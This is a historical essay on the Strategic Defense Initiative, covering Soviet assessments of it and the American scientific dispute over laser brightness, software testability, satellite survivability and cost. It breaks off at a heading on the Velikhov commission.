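# Soviet Assessments of the Strategic Defense Initiative and the Dispute over Its Feasibility

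## Reagan's 1983 proposal and the nuclear balance it touched

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on defence against Soviet ballistic missiles, rockets that could carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in a televised address on 23 March 1983, and his administration formally set it up in January 1984. Critics called it "Star Wars", and Soviet leaders opposed it for most of the decade.

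### The speech and the programme

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on American scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He offered no design, conceded that the task might not be finished before the end of the century, and expected "probably decades of effort". Meanwhile, the United States would keep and modernise its nuclear deterrent and stay within the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Reagan also acknowledged that defences "paired with offensive systems" can look like part of an aggressive policy, an argument Soviet leaders would press against him for years. He gave an assurance that his country sought neither superiority nor political advantage.

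Two days later Reagan signed a directive ordering a study of what missile defence could do for American strategy (Reagan Library, 1983). Two teams, known as Fletcher and Hoffman, carried it out. *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a primer for the US Congress (DiMaggio, Manfredi and Hildreth, 1986), summarises their conclusion that new technologies might provide options for defence and that pursuing them could strengthen deterrence.

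Reagan founded the programme on 6 January 1984 with a secret directive, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). In it he ordered a programme to demonstrate that such defences were technically feasible, and left any engineering design for a later decision. He gave priority to weapons that destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion. Research on nuclear-driven concepts would continue as a hedge, in case the Soviet Union broke out of the ABM Treaty with a defence of its own. He also wanted public statements about the programme to be "low key", which they were not for long. In March 1984 Lieutenant General James Abrahamson became director of the new Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which answered directly to the Secretary of Defense. (Some accounts give April, the month in which the encyclopaedia article *The Strategic Defense Initiative* places the organisation's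 charter.)

Abrahamson's office planned to spend about $26 billion over five to seven years and to decide in the early 1990s whether to proceed to development. DiMaggio and colleagues cite an estimate that the Defense Department would have spent about $12 billion on missile-defence research over the same period even without SDI. The program's budget was roughly $1.4 billion for fiscal year 1985, and the request for the following year was $3.7 billion.

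The research had five parts. The first was surveillance: finding and tracking missiles, telling warheads from decoys and checking whether a shot had worked. The second was directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam of light, particles or other radiation. Designs under study included lasers in orbit, lasers on the ground that would bounce their light off orbiting mirrors, and particle beams. The third was kinetic weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it at high speed. These included the most mature devices in the programme. The fourth was the computers and communications that would run the battle. The fifth was supporting work, such as research on how to protect the defence's own satellites.

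The purpose of the proposed defence remained unclear. Some people took Reagan's words as a promise of a perfect shield. Others argued that a defence could make missiles useless to a rational attacker by stopping most of them, since the attacker could not know in advance which would get through. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the research programme. It described a slower plan that began with research, followed by a decision to develop defences and then a negotiated transition in which both countries deployed them and cut their missiles. A Soviet expert assessing "SDI" in 1984 therefore had no fixed system to evaluate.

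### How a missile flies, and why defence affected offence

An intercontinental missile's flight has four phases, each of which presents a defender with a different problem. The boost phase runs from launch until the last rocket stage burns out. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at three to five minutes, and noted studies indicating that designers could shorten it to about one. During this phase the missile is a large target with a hot exhaust, and it still carries all its warheads, so one hit stops them all. In the post-boost phase a small manoeuvring stage releases warheads and decoys on separate paths. They coast through space during the midcourse phase, where there is no air to slow the light decoys and distinguish them from the warheads. In the terminal phase they re-enter the atmosphere, which slows the decoys more than the heavy warheads, but the defender has little time left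 to intercept.

SDI's planners cared so much about the boost phase because each missile that survived it would release many objects. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, an advocacy paper, reports that the Fletcher team assumed an attack by 2,000 missiles, each releasing "10 to 100 or more" objects. If all of the missiles survived the boost phase, the later layers of the defence would face between 20,000 and 200,000 objects. But the boost phase of a Soviet land-based missile took place over or near Soviet territory, out of reach of most weapons on American soil. To attack missiles in that phase, the United States would need weapons or mirrors in orbit, passing over the Soviet Union.

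Neither superpower in 1983 could protect its cities from the other's missiles. Each relied on deterrence by retaliation, the threat that enough of its weapons would survive any attack to destroy the attacker. A first strike, meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used, would undermine that threat, and each side suspected the other of preparing for one. American supporters of SDI held that Soviet missiles could already destroy America's land-based missiles in such an attack. A partial defence made the suspicion worse because, even if it could never stop a full attack, it might cope with the smaller, less coordinated retaliation that a country could launch after suffering a first strike.

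The ABM Treaty rested on a related idea, that neither side can comfortably accept a ceiling on missiles while the other is free to build defences. Suppose a government believes that 100 warheads must reach their targets to deter its rival. If the rival has no defence, 100 surviving warheads are enough. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the government needs 200, and it will probably want more because it cannot be sure the defence will stop only half. The two countries therefore coupled the treaty of 1972 with an interim agreement on offensive weapons.

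The ABM Treaty allowed laboratory research on any kind of missile defence. It restricted development and testing to fixed land-based systems and let each country deploy only one, which in the Soviet case protected Moscow. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that most defences using SDI's advanced technologies could not lawfully go beyond research. The programme could continue for some years within the treaty, but a working space-based defence would violate it.

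Soviet leaders had pursued missile defence in the 1960s. The historian Peter Westwick recounts in *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008) that they then accepted the American case for deterrence, only to see an American president turn against it. Supporters of SDI replied that the ABM Treaty had failed on its own terms, because the Soviet Union had kept adding offensive weapons far beyond what these supporters thought deterrence required.

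### The moment in 1983

Reagan gave his speech as the United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, from which they could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice. The United States was also modernising its long-range nuclear forces, which Soviet planners apparently thought would make it better able to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. The nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig argues in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviets saw these steps and the proposed defence as one coordinated attempt to change the strategic balance. Within days of the speech, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability.

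When the new missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks. A year later, the two governments agreed to resume negotiations, which would now cover space weapons as well as long-range and intermediate-range nuclear forces. Andropov had died by then. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died on 10 March 1985, shortly before the new talks were due to start, and Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

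### Who decided in Moscow

The Soviet response came out of several institutions whose interests did not always coincide.

- The Politburo was the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, and the highest political authority in the country. Large weapons programmes usually received their formal approval in joint decisions of the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the government.
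- The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries that designed and built weapons. It also set up the first official Soviet study of directed-energy weapons after Reagan's speech.
- The Ministry of General Machine Building, despite its name, was responsible for missiles and spacecraft. Its design bureaus had been working on space weapons since the 1970s.
- The Ministry of Radio Industry handled missile defence, early warning, and command and control.
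- The General Staff planned for the armed forces. One of its departments, under Nikolai Chervov, helped prepare the final form of arms-control documents.
- The Academy of Sciences supplied independent-minded experts, among them the plasma physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who advised the leadership and also spoke to American colleagues.

Soviet arms-control positions usually needed the agreement of the "Big Five", a group that included the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission. Westwick counts their three agencies among the main drivers of the reaction to SDI.

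### What the history rests on

For a long time historians had little evidence beyond participants' own accounts, which were inconsistent. Podvig notes that former Soviet officials usually insist they saw the limits of SDI very early and never changed policy because of it, but also admit that it seriously worried the leadership. Westwick complains that histories of SDI rely too heavily on participants' memoirs, and so give the decisions a coherence they may have lacked at the time.

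The best correction comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, now at the Hoover Institution in California. Kataev advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990, and he kept copies of official documents along with his own notes. Savranskaya (2025), in *Review Essay 124*, adds that he belonged to the staff group that prepared Politburo decisions on arms control. His papers give dates, programme names and test schedules that no memoir supplies. They are still the collection of one man who worked closely with the weapons industry, and they probably reveal more about programmes than about arguments inside the Politburo. Some of the memoranda answered American charges of treaty violation, so their writers had a reason to present Soviet work favourably. Kataev's notes on the agenda of the Military-Industrial Commission for the third quarter of 1983 cover about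 20 meetings, none of them on anything connected with Reagan's proposal. This is good evidence that the commission was not yet treating the proposal as urgent, but it doesn't rule out discussion elsewhere.

Interviews fill some of the gaps. Podvig interviewed weapons designers and officials in 2002, and Westwick interviewed a laser scientist in 2006. All of them were recalling events some two decades old, and the designers were discussing projects to which they had given their careers. Figures for Soviet military spending are even less reliable. Podvig distrusts them so much that he judges the scale of a programme by the hardware deployed and the flight tests carried out. This is sensible, though it misses money spent on paper studies.

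Declassified American intelligence estimates are plentiful and carefully dated, but they record only what analysts in Washington believed about Soviet thinking. According to Savranskaya, most estimates of the early 1980s exaggerated Soviet strategic capabilities and missed how weak the country was in the computing that space weapons would need.

### Alarm at a system that experts doubted

Many American physicists thought the defence could not work as advertised, and Soviet specialists were sceptical too. *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman 2023) reports that by the time Gorbachev came to power, Soviet defence and technical experts had completed a study that ruled out a leakproof defence. Key officials still worried. Soviet leaders denounced SDI at every opportunity and made arms reductions depend on limiting it, even though they could have let the Americans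 waste their money on it if it was going to fail.

Propaganda aimed at Western audiences would explain only some of the Soviet fixation on SDI, because the fixation gave American negotiators more leverage, as Westwick observes. It also showed in private. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his own advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Sagdeev later said that if the Americans had oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it".

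Podvig finds that in 1983, while Andropov was accusing the United States of preparing a first strike, none of the Soviet political leadership, military or defence industry grasped the scale of the American programme or took it into account in planning Soviet forces. On his reading of the documents, the military and the defence industry did not specifically consider SDI in their internal estimates until about 1985.

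## The American dispute over whether the system could work

By 1985 American scientists had been arguing in public for two years about whether SDI could work. Those who called it unworkable could mean that the beams were too weak, that nobody could trust the software, that the satellites would not survive an attack, or that the Soviet Union could add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add defences. These claims are largely independent. A laser bright enough to burn through a missile is no use if the enemy can destroy it first, and a defence without any lasers would still need software and satellites. Physicists could calculate a good deal about beams, but the arguments about cost rested mostly on guesses.

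### How bright a beam has to be

Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels. Light of wavelength λ leaving a mirror of diameter D spreads over an angle of roughly λ/D, so a wider mirror or a shorter wavelength keeps the beam tighter. Engineers combine these quantities with the laser's power P in a single number, brightness, which is the power the weapon sends into a unit of solid angle (a steradian). For a perfect beam from a mirror of area A,

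B = P·A/λ²

At a distance R, the intensity at the centre of the spot is B/R². The beam therefore takes F·R²/B to deliver an energy F to each square centimetre, so doubling the distance quadruples the time.

A perfect 25-megawatt laser with a mirror 10 metres across and a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, close to that of the hydrogen fluoride lasers in the American programme, would have a brightness of about 2.7 × 10^20 watts per steradian. At a range of 3,000 km, it would deliver about 3 kilowatts to each square centimetre of a missile. If 10 kilojoules per square centimetre are enough to disable the missile, the laser would have to stay on the same spot for about 3.3 seconds. A weapon 100 times less bright would need more than five and a half minutes. The boost phase of Soviet missiles of the time lasted three to five minutes, so the missile would have burned out and started releasing warheads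 before the weaker beam could disable it.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about the target. In *Star Wars Technology*, the Caltech laser scientist Amnon Yariv says that burning through a missile's skin takes roughly 30 kilowatts per square centimetre for one second, three times the energy assumed above. His formula also averages the beam's power over the whole spot instead of using the intensity at its centre, which lowers the calculated intensity by a factor of about 2.5. Together, these changes increase the time required from 3.3 seconds to about 25.

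Even at 3.3 seconds per missile, one laser could attack only about 54 missiles in three minutes or 90 in five, assuming it needed no time to turn from one to the next. Yariv puts the Soviet arsenal at about 1,400 missiles. If the Soviet Union launched them all at once, the United States would need between 16 and 26 of these lasers within 3,000 km of the missiles. Because satellites in low orbits keep moving around the Earth, most of them would be out of range at any given time. Yariv estimates this "absentee ratio" at about five satellites in orbit for every one in position, which brings the total to between 80 and 130. If Soviet designers shortened the boost phase to one minute, the total would rise to about 390.

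In practice, mirrors have flaws and satellites vibrate. The defender has to find the missile's body within a much brighter plume of exhaust and keep the beam on it to within a fraction of a metre from thousands of kilometres away. The missile may have a protective coating, or it may spin so that the beam cannot stay on one spot. Light from a laser on the ground also has to pass through turbulent air and bounce off at least two mirrors in space. Yariv calculates that a weapon that needed about 30 megawatts under ideal conditions would need as much as a gigawatt from the ground, roughly the output of a nuclear power reactor.

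### The physicists' panel

The American Physical Society (APS) produced the most thorough public assessment of beam weapons. Lubkin (1987) recounts in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* that the society's council authorised the study in November 1983 and hoped from the start that the panel would see classified work. Richard DeLauer, then an under secretary of defense, encouraged the plan because he thought an independent study could help unite scientists behind the president's aims.

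Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, chaired a panel of 16. Its members included Yariv and scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, the US Military Academy and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so it is hard to dismiss the panel as outsiders hostile to weapons work. Private foundations paid for the study, and SDI officials gave the panel classified briefings.

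Because of that access, the panel submitted its report for security review in September 1986. In December the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told the panel that roughly half of the text was classified. The panel rewrote sections, rejected a censored version in March 1987 and negotiated the return of some deleted passages. The APS released the report on 23 April 1987. The society's own review committee acknowledged small but significant deletions, some of them about what the Soviet Union could do in response, so the published report is probably weaker on that subject than the panel's private discussions were.

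In *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues concluded that the power and beam quality of every candidate weapon needed to improve by a factor of at least 100. The shortfall varied widely among the weapons.

| Weapon | Best result cited by Bloembergen and colleagues | Improvement they thought necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride and deuterium fluoride lasers, which run on a chemical reaction | Over 200 kilowatts (later corrected to over 1 megawatt) | 100-fold in power (later corrected to 20-fold) |
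| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | 100,000-fold in power |
| Excimer laser, which fires pulses of ultraviolet light | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | 10,000-fold in pulse energy |
| Free-electron laser, which draws light from a fast electron beam | Peak power of about 1 megawatt at a wavelength of 1 micrometre | An average of 1 gigawatt, after experiments to confirm several untested ideas |
| Neutral particle beam | The necessary energy or the necessary current, but not both in one machine | 100-fold in voltage and in the share of time the machine can run |
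| X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion | A demonstration that the effect exists | Unknown, because nobody had shown that it could make a useful weapon |

The supporting equipment also lagged behind. A ground-based laser would use a flexible mirror with small pistons behind it to cancel the distortion caused by air. Experimenters had made this work at low power with fewer than 100 pistons, and the panel thought a weapon would need more than 10,000. It also stressed that the improvements had to be compatible, since a laser 100 times more powerful would not help if it melted its own mirror.

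The panel estimated that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be necessary before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and survive. Building them would come later. The panel also said that there was not enough information to decide whether engineers could close the gaps. The most authoritative sceptical study therefore did not find that the defence was impossible. Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, a member of the panel, told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that everybody on it had agreed about the engineering difficulties, but that "there was no basic science that said you cannot do it".

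### The supporters' corrections

The American Physical Society's directed energy report quickly drew criticism from scientists involved in SDI. In May 1987 Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who both worked full-time on strategic defence, told a committee of House Republicans that the report contained errors of a factor of 10 to 100, all of which made the defence look harder than it was. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, called the report "not worthy of serious consideration". Both statements appear in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of reactions.

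The organisation's own comments were milder. It praised the technical chapters, called the conclusions "unduly pessimistic", and said its scientists had made large advances since the panel collected its data. Some of these advances were real but limited. For example, it reported that a test accelerator for particle beams had carried the full current at 5 million electron volts, and called the remaining step "a modest extrapolation". Wood and Canavan themselves wanted a beam of 100 million electron volts, 20 times that energy, and the panel thought a few hundred million were necessary.

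In November, Canavan and the panel's two chairmen debated ten points in *Physics Today*. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) is the best source on what the two sides actually disagreed about.

Canavan was right about one prominent number. The report's summary gave the power of existing hydrogen fluoride lasers as a little over 200 kilowatts, although a later chapter mentioned more than a megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel conceded the mistake, blamed it on changes in the classification rules during the security review, and reduced the gap between existing and required power from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. They added that the megawatt laser's design could not be scaled up to much higher powers, which would require a new design that nobody had yet demonstrated. The general finding of a gap of "two or more orders of magnitude" was therefore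 too strong for the hydrogen fluoride laser, the candidate closest to being a weapon. The much larger gaps for the other lasers in the table did not change.

A disagreement about distance had a bigger effect on the result. Wood and Canavan said that a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-metre mirror would be very effective against the existing generation of Soviet missiles. At a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, the formula gives this laser a brightness of about 8.6 × 10^18 watts per steradian, about one-thirtieth that of the idealised 25-megawatt weapon, so it would have to fire from closer range. Canavan calculated that with 100 satellites orbiting at 500 km, the average distance to a target would be about 720 km, where the laser would deliver 10 kilojoules per square centimetre in six seconds. Bloembergen and Patel answered that most designs they had seen put the satellites at about 1,000 km and had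 them shoot over about 2,000 km. At that range, the same laser would need 46 seconds to deliver the same energy per square centimetre.

Canavan preferred many small lasers for an economic reason. By his approximation, the number of satellites needed falls only with the square root of each laser's brightness. If each laser is a quarter as bright, the defence needs twice as many satellites, but if a satellite's mass is proportional to its brightness, the whole fleet weighs half as much. Bloembergen and Patel objected that large numbers of satellites in low orbits would be the easiest to attack.

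The dispute over excimer lasers was also about an assumption, in this case the size of the spot the beam would make on the target. The panel had said that a ground-based excimer laser must produce 100 megajoules in a pulse. Canavan used the panel's own equations and got 6 megajoules. He assumed a spot 10 cm in radius and 5 kilojoules on each square centimetre, or 1.6 megajoules in total, and multiplied by four to allow for losses on the way. Bloembergen and Patel accepted the equations, but said that 10 cm was the smallest spot for a valid laboratory test. A beam that had come up through the air and bounced between mirrors in space would be between 30 cm and a metre wide. It would then need at least 25 megajoules at the target, and so 100 at the ground. They added that Canavan had ignored the relay mirrors, and that SDI's own designers had dropped the option of many small ground-based lasers.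 Bloembergen and Patel seem to have had the stronger case on the ground-based weapons.

The chairmen concluded that nobody disputed the basic physics or the equations, but the two sides put different values into the equations. Canavan tended to choose values for a first defence against the missiles the Soviet Union already had, while the panel chose values for a mature defence against the missiles the Soviets might have by the time the system was ready. Park (1987), in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, defended the panel and noted that Wood and Canavan had made the only technical challenge to its work.

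The estimate of a decade caused less real disagreement than the newspapers suggested. It was an informed guess, and the panel's opponents did not have a better one. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization complained that nothing in the body of the report supported it, and Avizonis called it a "tremendous" overgeneralisation, since the work could take longer or much less time depending on the component. But Wood and Canavan said that decade-long timescales did not surprise people in the field. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a Heritage Foundation critique, likewise says scientists had long known that some beam weapons would take at least ten years.

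### Software that nobody could test

The panel did not assess the software. The best-known criticism of it had come two years earlier from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. In 1985 he joined a group that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization on computing for battle management, the work of tracking targets, assigning weapons to them and checking the results. Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the group had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why. He had never objected to military research in general, which made his resignation harder for SDI's supporters to dismiss.

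In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) starts from a difference between software and other engineering. The behaviour of a bridge or a radio amplifier follows continuous mathematics, so a small change in input produces a small change in output, and an engineer who tests a few points can be confident about the points in between. A program can be in an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in its input can send it down a completely different path. Nobody can test every state, and continuous mathematics can't cover the gaps between tests. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist of copies of small circuits that engineers can test one by one, whereas software has little of this repetition.

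All large programs share that problem, and many of them are still useful. Parnas then explained why software for missile defence would be worse. Its writers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of battle. The computers and communication links would be under attack, so nobody could predict which parts of the network would still be working. The program would have to meet strict deadlines while handling an unknown number of targets. It would also be larger than any earlier program and would connect sensors and weapons that other teams kept modifying.

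He put most stress on the problem of testing. In his experience, military software became reliable through use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix it, and soldiers in Vietnam wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Even after extensive tests, an unexpected sequence of events in the computers had stopped a space shuttle launch. A missile defence would have no realistic test before the war it was built for and no time for repairs during it. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this argument, the software might work the first time, but no one could know that in advance.

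Some people hoped that artificial intelligence would help, but Parnas explained in one of the essays why he did not expect it to make military software reliable. In the methods then in fashion, programmers took rules of thumb from human experts and added a new rule whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle. He thought this produced programs that were hard to understand and predict, which made them unsuitable for missile defence. He was equally doubtful about programs that write other programs and about mathematical proofs of correctness.

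The advisers he had left behind, who became known as the Eastport Study Group, replied in December 1985. They agreed that the software for some designs would be unmanageable, but they blamed the designs. Earlier planners had chosen the sensors and weapons first and assumed that programmers would connect them later. The group recommended developing battle management and the overall architecture together, and coordinating the system loosely so that groups of weapons could work largely on their own. They thought the software was feasible under those conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* makes a similar case for many separate computers, each with simpler software.

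Dividing the system into independent pieces is a good answer to part of Parnas's argument. It makes each program smaller, reduces the connections between programs, prevents one error from stopping everything, and allows engineers to test the pieces separately. It does much less to solve the problems of unknown decoys and the lack of a realistic test, and copies of the same program may all make the same mistake at once. But if the weapons share little information, several of them may shoot at one missile while another gets through. The later layers of the defence would also work better with data on which objects the earlier layers had already identified as decoys. The APS panel considered tracking tens or hundreds of thousands of objects a formidable task, and Yariv writes that its members saw coordination of the whole system as the most difficult part of the project.

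Other computer scientists thought the critics had claimed too much. *Computing for SDI* (1985) and *Statement on SDI* (1985) are unsigned drafts from the files of John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. The earlier draft objects that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The later one accuses colleagues of "wishful thinking" and of jumping from difficulty to impossibility. It also says that hardware had caused far more failures in the space program than software had, but admits that this claim rests on impressions from newspapers. NASA could also fly its missions again after a failure, an opportunity Parnas said a missile defence would lack.

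The objection about impossibility is a fair criticism of the headline on Parnas's resignation, but Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published that December, said only that reliable software "may be impossible". Parnas's central point, about confidence, does not depend on a law of computer science that rules out reliable software. The Office of Technology Assessment took a position close to his in its 1988 report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, which judged that there was a significant chance the software would fail catastrophically the first time the system went into battle.

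### Surviving an attack, and the price of one more missile

Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser to Reagan, turned the other two doubts into official tests. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, he said that the United States would deploy defences only if they met two conditions. They had to be able to survive an attack, or they might tempt an enemy to strike them first in a crisis. They also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning cheap enough to add that the other side would have no incentive to overcome them by adding offence. The administration adopted these criteria as policy, which gave critics a standard to hold it to.

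The cost test compares what the Soviet Union would spend to add a warhead with what the United States would spend to restore the protection it had before. If the warhead costs $10 million and restoring protection costs $15 million, the Soviet Union can cancel each American improvement for less than it cost, and has good reason to keep building. If restoring protection costs $5 million, building more warheads is a losing strategy. Whether a defence passes the test depends on these added costs, not on its total price.

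The APS panel judged the survival of satellites "highly questionable at present". A satellite follows a predictable orbit for years, while a missile's boost phase lasts a few minutes, and a satellite's mirrors and sensors are more delicate than a missile. The Soviet Union could attack the satellites with ground-based lasers, explosive mines in nearby orbits or nuclear weapons. Yariv compared the plan to "buying a Cadillac and parking it in a high-crime area every night". The system would be most vulnerable during assembly, when it would have too few satellites to protect one another.

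Progress in beam weapons might not favour the defender. The panel warned that a laser too weak to stop missiles could still threaten satellites. By the brightness formula, the weapon that needs more than five and a half minutes to disable a missile at 3,000 km can put the same energy on a satellite 300 km away in 3.3 seconds, and a satellite takes less energy to damage. X-ray lasers, if they worked, would be especially dangerous to the defence because a rocket could carry one up at short notice.

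Supporters had some reasonable objections. Holmes complained that the panel had called survival questionable without seriously analysing Soviet weapons or military tactics. The published report does discuss hardened satellites, manoeuvre, decoys and shooting back, but the panel itself said that a proper evaluation would have to consider them together. Its finding is best read as a strong warning. In its 1988 report, the Office of Technology Assessment also expressed concern about attacks on the satellites, and noted that there had been little analysis of threats from space-based weapons.

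Neither side had much evidence on cost. The panel suggested that the Soviet Union's options "may be less difficult and costly" than a defence, but it made no estimate. George Pake, who led the APS review committee, explained that nobody knew enough about the hardware to make one. Yariv offered "thousands of billions of dollars" for the whole system, which he described as "shooting wildly from the hip". Soviet scientists publicly made the same claim as the panel about relative costs. The physicist Roald Sagdeev says in *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* that his country could always foil the defence more cheaply.

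With a three-minute boost phase, 54 additional missiles launched from the same area would require one more idealised laser in position, and therefore about five more in orbit. If the missiles burn out in one minute, 18 would have the same effect. Nobody had built such a laser satellite by 1987, so nobody could know whether five would cost less than 54 missiles, or than 18 faster-burning ones. Cheaper rockets would not settle the question either. The APS pointed out in its press release that if the United States found a way to launch satellites cheaply, its opponents could use the same savings to build up their offence.

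Wood and Canavan made some of their best points about the drawbacks of the offence's countermeasures. A coating against lasers is heavy, and Canavan calculated that a missile protected by one would keep only 30 to 50 per cent of its warheads. Bloembergen and Patel, who assumed a coating half as thick, put the figure at 60 to 70 per cent. Even if a missile burns out early, the stage that carries its warheads has to climb to about 150 km before releasing them, because drag at lower altitudes would give the decoys away. Until then it remains a single target for any laser that can reach it. Wood and Canavan estimated that such lasers would have 100 to 150 seconds to attack the booster or this stage. This partly answers the claim that fast missiles would leave the defence only a minute, though the target is smaller and colder after the main engines stop.

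### A perfect shield or a useful one

Many of these disagreements look different depending on what the defence was meant to protect. Yariv counts about 10,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles. Stopping 90 per cent of them would be a remarkable achievement, but 1,000 would still arrive. That would be disastrous for cities, but the defence could still succeed in protecting American missiles in their silos, because an attacker could not count on destroying enough of them.

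The critics usually measured the programme against the more ambitious goal. Parnas took Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" as the requirement for the software, and concluded that nuclear weapons "will remain a potent threat". The council of the APS issued its own statement the day after it released the panel's report, opposing any early commitment to deployment. Its first reason was that even a very small percentage of warheads getting through would cause unprecedented death and suffering. That is a reason to doubt that any defence could save the population, even if all the lasers worked.

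The panel was more careful than the council, tying its brightness requirements to a defence of the entire nation, including its cities, that destroyed missiles in the boost phase. It said other uses, such as telling decoys from warheads to help defend military sites, would require less brightness. Supporters were therefore right that the report could not show that every form of missile defence was out of reach. The report also did not examine kinetic weapons, which Holmes thought could form a first defence in the 1990s and which the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had come to favour for the near term while the panel was at work. Wood and Canavan also saw a benefit in a defence that forced Soviet missiles to carry fewer warheads, even if it never shot one down.

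Supporters also changed the goal when it suited them. Reagan had presented the initiative as a way out of the nuclear threat, but a system that protected missile silos would leave Americans living with that threat. The government's technical experts had begun with a narrower task. According to the *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study*, James Fletcher's team was to describe "a technically feasible research and development program", and a research programme can be feasible even if the defence it is meant to produce is not. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz, two members of the Eastport group, similarly told their critics that they had dealt only with technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy.

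The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished between the goals more consistently than most. In 1985 it concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. In 1988 it judged that, under optimistic assumptions, a first system of kinetic weapons might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might stop anything from a few warheads to a modest fraction of a Soviet attack.

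Parnas's argument about trust also depends on whether the defence is meant to save cities or deter a first strike. An American president who wanted to rely on it to save cities would need confidence that the software would work. Doubt about the software could still deter a Soviet general planning a first strike, because he would need confidence that it would fail and could not test it either.

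## What Soviet scientists and commissions concluded

Soviet specialists had reason to doubt beam weapons because they had spent years trying to build them. Zarubin (2002), in *Academician Basov, high-power lasers and the antimissile defence problem*, describes a large programme on high-power lasers and laser radar that ran from 1964 to 1978 under the physicist Nikolai Basov. He emphasises the lasers with unusual properties, new research teams and new test facilities that it produced. But Podvig reports that Moscow ended the missile-defence part of the work, called Terra-3, in 1978 because it had failed to show the performance needed to intercept warheads.

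### Beams and interceptors before 1983

Evgeny Velikhov, who became the best-known Soviet critic of SDI, explained the difficulty of destroying warheads with lasers in his 1989 article *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. A warhead is small and hard to find, and it is already built to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, so a laser has to stay on it for a long time to damage it. The beam also has to get through the air with enough power left. According to Velikhov, it was obvious from the start that the effort was almost certainly futile.

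This experience was relevant to SDI but did not show whether the system was feasible. Soviet scientists had learned how hard it was to build a powerful laser, point it and send its beam through air. But Terra-3 was meant to hit warheads near the end of their flight, whereas the American designers wanted to hit missiles in the boost phase, when the target is much less resistant to heat. Soviet scientists had not tested a laser against this easier target or tried to fire one from orbit.

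Velikhov also dates the end of the early beam work differently from Podvig. He says the government stopped the programme around 1972, after Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on magnetic fusion, opposed the idea and scientists sent the government a critique at the insistence of the nuclear-weapons physicist Yuli Khariton. The two accounts may describe different projects. Near Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, builders had early on abandoned an underground hall, begun around 1970 for a laser meant to be powered by chemical explosions. Velikhov mentions the empty structures there as a reminder of the work that stopped. Podvig's date of 1978 is safer for Terra-3 itself, since he relies on Zarubin's history and an internal Soviet memorandum.

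Two other proposals went through review before Reagan's speech. In 1969 Gersh Budker, a designer of particle accelerators, suggested putting neutral particle beams in space, but critics in the Academy of Sciences defeated the idea. Around 1980 Vladimir Chelomei, who designed rockets for the Soviet missile and space programmes, took a plan for a defence using space-based interceptor missiles directly to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Velikhov thought the plan very similar to the first-phase system that the Reagan administration proposed in its last year. A commission chaired by Vitali Shabanov, a deputy defence minister, rejected Chelomei's plan after a heated debate.

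Velikhov says these disputes "vaccinated" Soviet scientists against such ideas and let them answer Reagan quickly. He had an interest in telling the story this way, since his article, adapted from one in a Foreign Ministry journal, was about how scientists had restrained the arms race. Still, the rejections matter because Moscow turned down its own designers in secret, before there was any American programme to denounce, and so had nothing to gain in propaganda.

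### The Velikhov commission

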